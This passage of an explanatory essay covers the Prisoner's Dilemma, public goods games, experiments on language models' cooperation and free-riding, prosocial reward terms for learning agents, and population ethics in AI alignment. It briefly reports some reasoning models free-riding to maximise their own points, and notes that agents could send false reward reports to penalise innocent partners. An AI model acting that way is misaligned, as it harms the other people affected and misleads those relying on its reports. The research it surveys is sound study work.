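silent: −1 × p − 4 × (1 − p) = 3p − 4

testify: 0 × p − 3 × (1 − p) = 3p − 3

Testifying is better by exactly one year whatever p is, so you don't need to predict what your partner will do. The same holds for your partner, so you both testify and get three years each.

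This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. If you both testify, whichever of you switches to silence gets four years instead of three. No other pair of choices is an equilibrium. If you are both silent, either of you can go free by testifying, and if only one of you is silent, that one can serve one year less by testifying too. The equilibrium is the second-worst outcome for each of you and the worst for the pair, with six years in total compared with two if you both stay silent.

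The calculation assumes that p is the same whichever option you choose. This is false for two copies of a deterministic program with identical inputs, because they always make the same choice. Their only possible results are one year each or three years each, so silence is better.

The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. Suppose four players have 10 units each, which they can keep or put into a common pot. The pot doubles, and all four players share it equally. If everyone contributes, the pot grows from 40 to 80 and each player gets 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If only three contribute, the pot grows from 30 to 60 and each player gets 15, but the fourth player also keeps the original 10 and ends up with 25.

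| Other players who contribute | Your payoff if you contribute | Your payoff if you withhold | Group total if you contribute | Group total if you withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 60 | 50 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

Withholding always gains you 5 and lowers the group's total by 10. Each unit in the pot pays half a unit to every player, so a contributor loses half a unit while the other three gain one and a half between them. The only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, which leaves everyone with 10 instead of the 20 they would have if all had contributed. Economists call this a social dilemma because each agent's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off. This game is a social dilemma whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players.

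The tragedy of the commons is a similar problem in which people use up a shared resource. For example, every shepherd grazes as many sheep as possible on a shared pasture to spare his own land, until the pasture dies. AI companies' web crawlers have already overused a shared resource in this way. According to Willis and colleagues, crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting sites sent so many requests that some of the sites went offline.

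### Are the payoffs to blame?

A game theorist can reply that none of this counts against maximising utility. If the prisoners care about each other, or about keeping a promise, then years in prison are the wrong numbers to put in the payoff table. *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, an online essay, describes the same reasoning for games played for money. A utility function should include everything an agent values, so if the players value fairness, the cash amounts aren't their real payoffs. The author also doubts that a true Prisoner's Dilemma exists. A commenter responds that some people are selfish enough to face one, and that most of us sometimes deal with people we care almost nothing about.

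Kuipers mostly agrees with the game theorist. In *Trust and Cooperation* he changes the payoffs so that staying silent becomes the better choice. If readers object that this is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, he answers that this is the point, because when maximising utility gives an obviously worse result than the alternatives, the model is likely to be wrong. That inference is too quick, because two prisoners who care only about their own sentences will both testify, and a model that predicts this is correct however bad the result.

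He also answers critics who want the model to include only "objective" payoffs, such as money or jail time. He argues that a poker program that considers only the value of its cards will play badly, because good players also judge whether an opponent is likely to bluff. But an opponent's readiness to bluff affects the probabilities of outcomes, and a player who cares only about money can still estimate it. The example therefore shows that agents need beliefs about each other's character, but it doesn't show that trustworthiness belongs in the utility function.

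The game theorist's reply works better for people than for machines. People have values before anybody models them, so a payoff table can misdescribe those values. A robot that plans with an explicit utility function has whatever objective its designer wrote. If that objective is the robot's own parcel count, a table of parcel counts describes it accurately, and the bad equilibrium is a real prediction. On the game theorist's account, the fault then lies with the designer rather than the decision rule, which was already Kuipers's view.

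Agents also don't have to be selfish to end up in a dilemma. Suppose each prisoner has an AI lawyer that only wants the shortest sentence for its client. The payoff table is the same, so both lawyers advise testifying and both clients get three years. The dilemma arises because each agent ignores someone its choice affects, and an agent devoted to another person can do that as completely as a selfish one.

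### Repeated play as a partial remedy

Agents that care only about their own payoffs may still cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose each prisoner stays silent until the other testifies, then testifies in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, staying silent forever is worth −1/(1 − γ). Testifying now gives 0 in this round and −3 in every later one, which is worth −3γ/(1 − γ). Silence is at least as good when γ is 1/3 or more. We can also read γ as the probability that there will be another round.

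Kuipers considers this remedy fragile. It gives different answers for finite and infinite series of games, it usually assumes that the players repeat exactly the same game, and its calculations require a lot of knowledge and computing power. In a finite series with a known last round, both prisoners testify in that round because they have no future cooperation to protect. By backward induction, the same reasoning then applies to every earlier round. Even in an endless series, testifying every time remains an equilibrium, because neither prisoner gains by being the only silent one. In larger groups, a player in the public goods game who withholds a contribution to punish one free-rider also punishes everyone who contributed.

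People don't follow backward induction very closely. Affonso (2026) reports in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that 10 to 20% of people typically still cooperate in the last round of a finite series. Affonso tested 25 language models on 38 games and found that their behavior varies far more. In ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and in 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, as if it cooperated only to protect its reputation for later rounds. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

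Some models respond to the prospect of future rounds without appearing to reason backwards from the end. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of various sizes play a four-player public goods game. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end, but didn't start withholding when told that a round was the last. Teo suggests that they had learnt to associate open-ended games with cooperation and weren't working out the consequences for the game they were playing.

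Cooperation in repeated games also depends on remembering what others did, but more memory can lower average earnings. In a repeated public goods game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B earned an average of 1.43 when it could see one earlier round and 1.04 when it could see eighty. Under the same conditions, Llama-3.3-70B earned 1.50 however much history it saw. A designer can't count on repetition to produce cooperation without testing the particular model.

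### Reasoning models and free-riding

A language model in one of these games receives no reward. Its training is over, and the points are only numbers in a prompt, so experimenters have to find out whether it acts to maximise them.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a single-round game with the same structure as the example above. Each of four players either contributes everything or keeps it, and the pot is doubled. They ran 100 trials per model and compared models that answer directly with related ones that reason first.

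| Model without reasoning | Contributed | Model with reasoning | Contributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93% |

Prompting GPT-4o to work through fifteen steps before deciding lowered its rate from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one five-step example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Here the model took its own points as the goal while planning its answer, making the same shift from ranking to payoff that human modellers make.

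Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players in the same group, but the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned in total. GPT-4o also gave less over time when it played with o1. This is what we would expect in a public goods game if some players maximise their own payoff and others respond to what the other players do.

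Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave the players a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and contributions to the pot multiplied by 1.6. Before each round, every player chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. The researchers counted giving 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. This made up 69% of o1-mini's choices and 51% of o1-preview's, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B never did it. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama gave 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in the experiment that inspired the design. Those people mainly punished free-riders, but the models more often rewarded contributors.

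These two experiments don't show that reasoning in general makes models selfish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed when it reasoned. OpenAI's o3-mini had no free-riders at medium effort and gave more on average at high effort than at low effort. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each for o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview. In Affonso's larger sample, the developer predicted cooperation better than reasoning ability, size or generation did. Cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive Google models and fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive small OpenAI models, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Differences in developers' training choices are a more likely explanation for this pattern than reasoning.

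Models that answer without a separate reasoning stage can drift towards free-riding too. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had ten agents play a game in which contributions to a shared pot were tripled. They tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Contributions began at around 55% of each agent's wealth and typically fell over the ten rounds. Replacing one of the ten agents with a program that always gave everything stopped the decline. When the researchers moved the agents to a single round with strangers, most went back to acting in their own interest.

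Small changes to a prompt can have effects as large as some of these differences between models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that reversing the order of two options cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. In the first round of his public goods game, eight of eleven models gave about as much as people do, but none matched what people give by the end. A single-round result is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave over a longer game.

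### Paying when there is nothing to protect

Giving in a public goods game costs the giver and helps the others, so it could come from concern for the group. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game in which giving sometimes helps nobody. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. They never get these payments back. If the pool falls short of the 120-unit target, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p, which the players know. An equal share of the target is 20 units.

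If everyone pays that share, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each expects to keep 40 × (1 − p). So for players who don't mind risk, reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only when p is above one half. When p is zero, any payment is lost, so an agent would pay nothing whether it maximised its own payoff or everyone's.

Huynh and colleagues ran ten games for each model at zero risk, with copies of the same model in all six seats. The usual prompt called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target, and didn't give the players a personal goal. A second version removed this loaded wording, and a third also told each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average payment per player.

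| Model | Usual prompt | Neutral wording | Only own payoff matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Under the usual prompt, four of the five models paid when there was no risk, and three of those paid about an equal share. Raising the risk hardly changed what these three paid. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk but about 20 at every other level, including 10%, where players who pay nothing can expect to keep 36. Grok 4.20 paid far more than its share and often kept paying after the pool reached its target. People did respond to the size of the risk in the original human experiment, where half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

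When the researchers asked the models separately which strategy would earn more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly for both low and high risk, but they paid nearly the same amount in both cases. Strong risk aversion could explain that, but not paying at zero risk. Some of Grok's late payments may come from poor arithmetic, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

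### Do these agents fit the own-reward picture?

In these games, at least, o1-mini and GPT-5 Nano behave much like the textbook player who keeps everything. But the models that contribute at zero risk fit neither self-interest nor concern for others, because they give up points without helping anyone. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may split a burden equally by default when nobody has told them what to aim for, and they caution against inferring a preference for cooperation from such behaviour. The same caution applies to GPT-4o's near-perfect record in the public goods game, because a model that always contributes its share would look the same whether or not it cared about the group.

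The third prompt shows how easily an instruction can make a model pursue its own reward. One sentence about cash payoffs brought Claude's and Gemini's payments at zero risk down from about 20 to almost nothing. With that sentence, GPT-5.6 Luna also began to respond to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 on average at 10% and 20.1 at 90%, which is closer to how a player maximising its own expected payoff would behave. Whoever deploys a model can therefore make it much more or less self-interested than its default.

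Willis and colleagues studied the instructions users might give their assistants. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three social dilemmas, under selfish or collective instructions, and turn the strategies into code. The effect of a selfish instruction depended on the model. In the public goods game, groups running only Gemini's selfish strategies still did fairly well, while groups running only GPT's did almost as badly as possible.

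They then simulated 512 users who each picked a model and an instruction, played in groups, and tended to copy users who had earned more. In public goods games with four players, 40% of users ended up with collective instructions, and the groups achieved 65% of the possible gain in welfare over the worst outcome. With 64 players, the figures were 11% and 4%. Free-riding is more tempting in a larger group because a player who puts one unit into a pot that is then doubled gets back half a unit with four players, but only 1/32 of a unit with 64. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, so real users would probably change their assistants more slowly. But they would have the same reason to switch, even if every available model cooperated by default.

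## Adding concern for others to an agent's reward

The smallest repair is to add a term for others' welfare to the agent's own reward and have the agent maximise the sum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police offer the same deal, but each prisoner now cares about the other's sentence as well as their own.

### Weighted sums, angles and inequity

A weighted sum is the simplest utility of this kind. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave learning agents the form

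U = (1 − v) × own reward + v × partner's reward

An agent with v = 0 is selfish, one with v = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, and one with v = 1 ignores its own. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the agent's choices, so for any v below 1 we can also write its objective as own reward + w × partner's reward, where w = v/(1 − v).

Psychologists call a person's attitude to such trade-offs their social value orientation. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists several. Selfish people maximise their own success (w = 0), prosocial people maximise collective welfare (w = 1), and competitive people maximise their advantage over others (w = −1). Altruists maximise only the benefit to others.

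McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this orientation into an angle:

θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

If an agent earns 4 and the others average 4, the angle is 45°. If the others average 1, it is 14°. Each agent has a target angle, and its utility is

U = own reward − k × |target angle − θ|

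where k sets the strength of the penalty. The target is 0° for a selfish agent, 45° for a prosocial one and 90° for an altruist. The angle depends only on how the rewards compare, so the penalty is zero for a 45° agent whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 10. The penalty pushes this agent towards an equal split, whereas a weighted sum with w = 1 aims for the largest total.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike inequality, but not equally in both directions. As Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, write the formula, agent i in a group of N has the utility

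Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where r is reward and both sums run over the other agents. The weight α penalises being behind and β penalises being ahead, roughly like envy and guilt. Suppose three agents earn 2, 5 and 8, and the middle one has α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. It loses 0.75 for being 3 behind the richest and 0.3 for being 3 ahead of the poorest, which leaves a utility of 3.95. It could raise this by destroying some of the richest agent's reward, which helps nobody else.

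### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a changed utility

Testifying takes one year off your own sentence and adds three to your partner's, whatever your partner does. If you maximise your own payoff plus w times your partner's, your utilities are

partner silent: −1 − w for silence, −4w for testifying

partner testifies: −4 for silence, −3 − 3w for testifying

Whatever your partner does, silence is better by 3w − 1, so it is the best choice once w exceeds 1/3. You can value a year of your own almost three times as highly as a year of your partner's and still do best by staying silent.

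In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers instead adds 1 to the utility of staying silent and subtracts 1 from the utility of testifying, to reflect how trustworthy each prisoner has shown themselves to be. If the bonus and penalty are both b, the utility of staying silent exceeds that of testifying by 2b − 1, so silence is the better choice whenever b is above 1/2.

| You | Partner | Own sentence only | Partner's at half weight | Kuipers's bonus and penalty |
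| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | Silent | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Testify | Silent | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Silent | Testifies | −4 | −4 | −3 |
| Testify | Testifies | −3 | −4.5 | −4 |

The two additions behave differently when the deal changes. If the police multiply every sentence by ten, the weight w still only has to exceed 1/3, but the bonus has to exceed 5. If testifying no longer affected the partner's sentence, a prisoner who weighs both sentences would testify, while a prisoner with Kuipers's bonus would stay silent, because the bonus rewards silence regardless of its effect on the partner.

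Inequity aversion has a weaker effect here. If your partner stays silent, testifying puts you four years ahead and gives you a payoff of −4β, so silence is better when β is above 1/4. But if your partner testifies, silence gives you −4 − 4α and testifying gives you −3, so testifying is better however strong your envy or guilt. Two prisoners with β above 1/4 therefore have two equilibria, one where both stay silent and one where both testify.

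Kuipers replies that changing the game is the point. That is good enough for a designer, because a robot with the new objective will stay silent. The bonus needs more support as an account of people, because every b above 1/2 gives the same answer and Kuipers has no separate evidence for b = 1. But we could test that value. A prisoner with b = 1 would serve up to two extra years to avoid betraying a partner, and would testify if doing so saved three years.

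### Learning agents, apples and a dirty river

A learning agent has to discover cooperation by trial and error, so a formula that works in theory may still fail in training. Peysakhovich and Lerer began with the Stag Hunt, in which two agents earn 2 each if both hunt a stag, while an agent that forages earns 1 whatever its partner does. Suppose an agent that hunts alone loses 2. A selfish agent should then hunt only if it thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to hunt. For an agent that counts both rewards equally, the threshold falls to 37.5%, because it also counts the partner's loss if it leaves the partner to hunt alone. In their two-player experiments, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. But in a five-player game where the result depended on the lowest effort any player made, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

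The Stag Hunt is an easy case, since nobody gains by deserting a partner who hunts. Hughes and colleagues studied two harder games, which later researchers adopted as standard tests. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing if too much waste collects in a river, and cleaning the river earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch stripped of apples never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50. Groups of five selfish learners did badly at both games.

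Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents began cleaning regularly. Envy worked best in Harvest, where a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining agents that took too many, although the group lost much of its reward to fines. Hughes and colleagues attribute much of the effect to timing. A selfish learner struggles to connect eating an apple now with a bare patch much later, whereas guilt or envy changes an agent's reward immediately. When they delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup, the benefit disappeared.

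McKee and colleagues found that agents can earn a high total reward that is divided very unequally among them. They trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The equality score in the table is 1 when everyone earns the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Population | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
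| All selfish (0°) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All prosocial (45°) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents have to eat them. In the altruistic populations, a few agents specialised in eating while the rest worked for them. The mixed populations mostly avoided this division, but a designer would have to know the right mixture in advance.

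Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others with concern for equality in one formula. For two agents it is

U = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1 this is the weighted sum, and lower values favour equal rewards. For example, if a and ρ are both 1/2, rewards of 9 and 1 count as 4, while rewards of 5 and 5 count as 5. In a two-agent Cleanup game where cleaning failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine of ten training runs, and the pair earned 0.31 per step. Agents trained on the average of both rewards earned 0.18, and in all ten runs one agent cleaned while the other ate. So training can settle on a poor result even when the objective is the group's total, partly because each agent has trouble telling what its own actions contributed.

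### How much self-interest can remain?

Instead of trying out weights until something works, a researcher can measure how much concern a game requires. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a share s of its own reward and split the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents:

new reward = s × own + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others'

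The game's self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while everyone still prefers to cooperate. It is 3/4 in our Prisoner's Dilemma. In a public goods game that doubles the pot, it is 2/n for n players, which is 1/2 for four players but only 1/32 for 64. Even then, each of the 64 players can count its own reward about twice as much as any other individual's.

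The share of its own reward that each player can keep also depends on who affects whom. In one three-player dilemma in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), every player's choice affects both others, and each player can keep 3/5 of its reward. In another, each player's choice affects only one other, and each player can keep 3/4 if it gives the remaining quarter to the player whose choice affects it.

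*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) introduced an older measure, the smallest share of the total welfare that players must receive before *some* equilibrium is best for the group. Learning agents could still settle in a worse equilibrium, so Willis, Du and colleagues first trained seven agents to be selfish, then lowered s step by step to see when they would start cooperating. In Harvest, the group's total rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. In Cleanup, the switch came between 0.29 and 0.25. An agent values its own apple about 2.5 times as much as another agent's at s = 0.29 in Harvest, and about twice as much at s = 0.25 in Cleanup. These estimates come from only five training runs per setting, and agents that had never learnt to be selfish cooperated even at a slightly higher s.

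One agent in Cleanup became a full-time cleaner and ate no apples. That agent gets a share of everyone's harvest if the exchange is a real payment, but if the designer has only rewritten its objective, it keeps cleaning and gets nothing.

### Agents that can't see each other's rewards

These agents all use the others' rewards directly, which is possible in a simulation but rarely elsewhere. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents that see what others do and what happens to them, but not what rewards they receive. Each agent learns from experience to predict its own reward, then uses what it learned to estimate the others' rewards. An agent that once earned 10 by reaching an open door assumes that another agent at the door has earned 10 too.

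They first tested this in a game called Escape Room. At least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before any agent at the door can earn 10 points, so the best possible total is 17. Ordinary selfish learners never pulled the lever and earned nothing. The best agents that could see others' rewards and the best that had to estimate those rewards both reached 17.

In Cleanup, agents that saw the true rewards and whose own reward also rose when the others did well produced the most, 1,530 in total, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that used estimates produced about 12% less, but each of the five earned about 270 and they shared the cleaning almost equally. The estimates were less useful in Harvest, where the best agents that used them doubled the selfish learners' total but agents with access to the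 true rewards produced even more. Nearly all of those extra apples went to one agent.

Inequity aversion also failed when each agent could see only part of the map. The agents estimated the others' prospects from what they could see and reacted to inequalities that didn't exist. Agents that instead aimed for the others to do well kept cooperating when these estimates affected only how strongly they learnt from each action.

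The method assumes that everyone values the same things equally. When Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest, each agent judged the others' rewards by what an apple was worth to itself. Those two ate about as many apples as each of the others, so they ended with about twice the reward. No group gave them more apples to maximise the total reward, or fewer to equalise rewards, even when the agents could see the true rewards.

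The researchers could specify that an apple was worth twice as much to one agent as to another. With people, however, each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, so w has no meaning until someone justifies a common scale. If we recorded your partner's sentence in months and yours in years, the threshold for w would drop from 1/3 to 1/36.

### Selfish partners

An agent with w above 1/3 stays silent even if it knows that its partner will testify. It serves four years and the partner goes free. Silence still leads to fewer total years in prison, because the two would serve six years between them if both testified. But the altruist serves the whole sentence, so its owner has a reason to replace it with a selfish agent.

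Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" and note that guilt worked only when most of the group had it. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and suggest strategies that cooperate only if the partner does. Such a strategy protects the agent, but the agent no longer simply maximises a fixed weighted sum of the rewards.

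*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) has agents compare rewards and transfer the difference to each other, which makes exploitation unprofitable. If one prisoner testifies and the other doesn't, the transfer swaps their payoffs, so the one who testified gets −4 and the silent one gets 0. Silence is then each prisoner's best choice, whatever the other does. But the transfers depend on what agents report about their own rewards, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send false reports and penalize partners that did nothing wrong.

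### Choosing the weights

Most of these weights come from trial and error. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. McKee and colleagues chose k separately for each game, and Wei and colleagues did the same with ρ.

Weights that suit one game can fail in another. Altmann and colleagues used α = 5 and β = 0.05 for their inequity-averse baseline, which failed to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma both before and after they rescaled the payoffs. With their payoffs, β must exceed 1/3 for cooperating to be the best reply even to a cooperator, so 0.05 was too low. Multiplying everyone's rewards by the same number leaves inequity-averse choices unchanged, so rescaling didn't cause the failure. Rescaling does affect fixed payments like Kuipers's bonus. When Altmann and colleagues changed the size of the rewards during training, agents that exchanged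 tokens of a fixed value cooperated less in almost every test, while agents that paid each other the difference mostly cooperated as much as before.

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, had a program learn the shared term. They recorded 500 runs of a Harvest-like game with two agents moving at random, and removed some of the apples halfway through each run. They ranked the runs by how well the group coped, based on apples eaten, apples left, inequality and time between meals. They then fitted a reward function that scored the better runs higher, and added it to each agent's own reward.

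Agents trained on the combined reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 test episodes. In a larger game with four agents, this happened in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for selfish learners. Average consumption was 22.9 apples, compared with 16.7 for selfish learners. The tests didn't include inequity-averse or prosocial agents, so they don't show that learning the term works better than choosing weights by hand. The researchers still designed the six features in the reward function, picked the best of 27 versions, and decided which four measures of group welfare to use.

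The measure used to compare agents can change which agent looks best. Mohamed and colleagues found that the best Cleanup agents by total reward were ones that saw the true rewards, while the best by a measure that also favours equality were ones that estimated them.

### People outside the game

Every formula here sums or averages over the players, so it leaves out anyone else their choices affect. Two burglars who care about each other's sentences will both stay silent, which is better for them but perhaps not for their victims. Two rival shops that each count half of the other's profit have a reason to keep prices high, which leaves their customers worse off.

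Willis, Du and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange a share of their profits so that each has less reason to overfish. This would probably protect the fish, but it could also give the nations a reason to catch less than they sustainably could and charge more. The formula gives no weight to the people who buy the fish. A designer could add them as players, but would first have to decide who else to include.

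## Whose welfare counts, and what welfare is

In the film *Robot & Frank*, a care robot has to keep an old man active and healthy, so it helps him return to his career as a jewel thief. Kuipers uses the film to show how a robot can follow its instructions exactly and still do harm. The burglaries are good for Frank, so they meet the robot's objective, which leaves out the people who own the jewels.

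### The user, the owner and everyone else

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A directly aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on other people. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommender system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is making politics more polarised, and carries on. The system is directly aligned with Mark but not socially aligned. If the polarisation had dismayed him, the system would have failed at direct alignment too, because its objective would have left out something he cared about.

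Korinek and Balwit use "operator" to mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, but these may be different people. Suppose Frank's daughter pays for the robot and wants him to stay out of prison, while Frank wants to steal and the manufacturer wants to sell a subscription. The designer has to choose among these three before considering the jeweller.

An objective can include everyone's welfare and still allow an AI system to make some people worse off. When one company's system wins customers from another, the second company loses money without having agreed to it. Korinek and Balwit still count such a system as socially aligned if the competition is lawful and benefits consumers. They ask only that the system balance benefits and harms as society would choose.

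That standard leaves open who belongs to society. Korinek and Balwit include the people a system affects only "to the extent that society views this as desirable". If a society cares nothing about hens, a system that runs its egg farms could ignore them and still be socially aligned. If hens do count, they may outweigh people. On a farm with five workers and 20,000 hens, the hens outweigh the workers four to one even if each hen counts for a thousandth of a person. Future people, like hens, can't tell anyone what they want, so their place in the objective also depends on people alive now. Korinek and Balwit add that larger groups agree on less, so a system that has to serve more people gets fewer clear instructions.

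### Why future people are a special difficulty

Choices made now affect how many people will exist in the future and how well they will live. Suppose a program helps a health service divide its budget between fertility treatment and hip replacements. To compare the results, the program needs a rule for ranking populations of different sizes.

The obvious rule is to add up everyone's welfare, counting a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it as zero. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that this rule leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, and two trillion people at level 1 have twice as much. Arrhenius recounts in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value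 Imprecision* that Parfit's examples of lives just worth living included those of early animals with pleasures like a lizard's when it basks in the sun. A designer who also counts animal welfare might therefore have to prefer a large enough population of contented lizards to a population of flourishing people.

Averaging avoids this but has a worse problem. If 1,000 people are at welfare level 100, adding 1,000 more at level 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding one person in torment, at level −100, lowers it only to 99.8. Under the average rule, adding the tormented person is therefore better than adding the 1,000 others.

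The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no rule avoids every problem of this kind. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents the simplest of them, which has four premises:

- Quality: there is some population of equally and very well-off people that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
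- Dominance addition: making everyone in a population better off while adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make it worse.
- Inequality aversion: if some people are well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for all of them to live at one level in between, even if that level is only just above the lower one.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

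Suppose population A, a billion people at level 100, is of the kind the quality premise describes. We can compare it with three other populations.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 billion at 100 | 100 billion | 100 |
| B | 1 billion at 101, 199 billion at 1 | 300 billion | 1.5 |
| C | 200 billion at 2 | 400 billion | 2 |
| D | 200 billion at 3 | 600 billion | 3 |

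B is at least as good as A by dominance addition, since the original billion are better off and the newcomers' lives are worth living. C is at least as good as B by inequality aversion. (If 199 billion badly off people aren't enough for that premise, we can use a larger number.) D is better than C by egalitarian dominance, so D is better than A. But lives at level 3 are barely worth living, so A is at least as good as D by the quality premise. The four premises therefore can't all be true.

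Every consistent rule must therefore violate at least one of them. Adding up welfare violates quality, and averaging violates dominance addition. Ranking populations by their best-off member violates inequality aversion, because C has nobody near level 101. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but violates dominance addition. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius (1999) gives an example with a critical level of 10. Ten people at level 5 count for 10 × (5 − 10) = −50, while one person at level −10 counts for −20. Under this rule, it is better to create one person whose life is worse than nothing than ten people whose lives are worth living.

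### Should a powerful AI do without a utility function?

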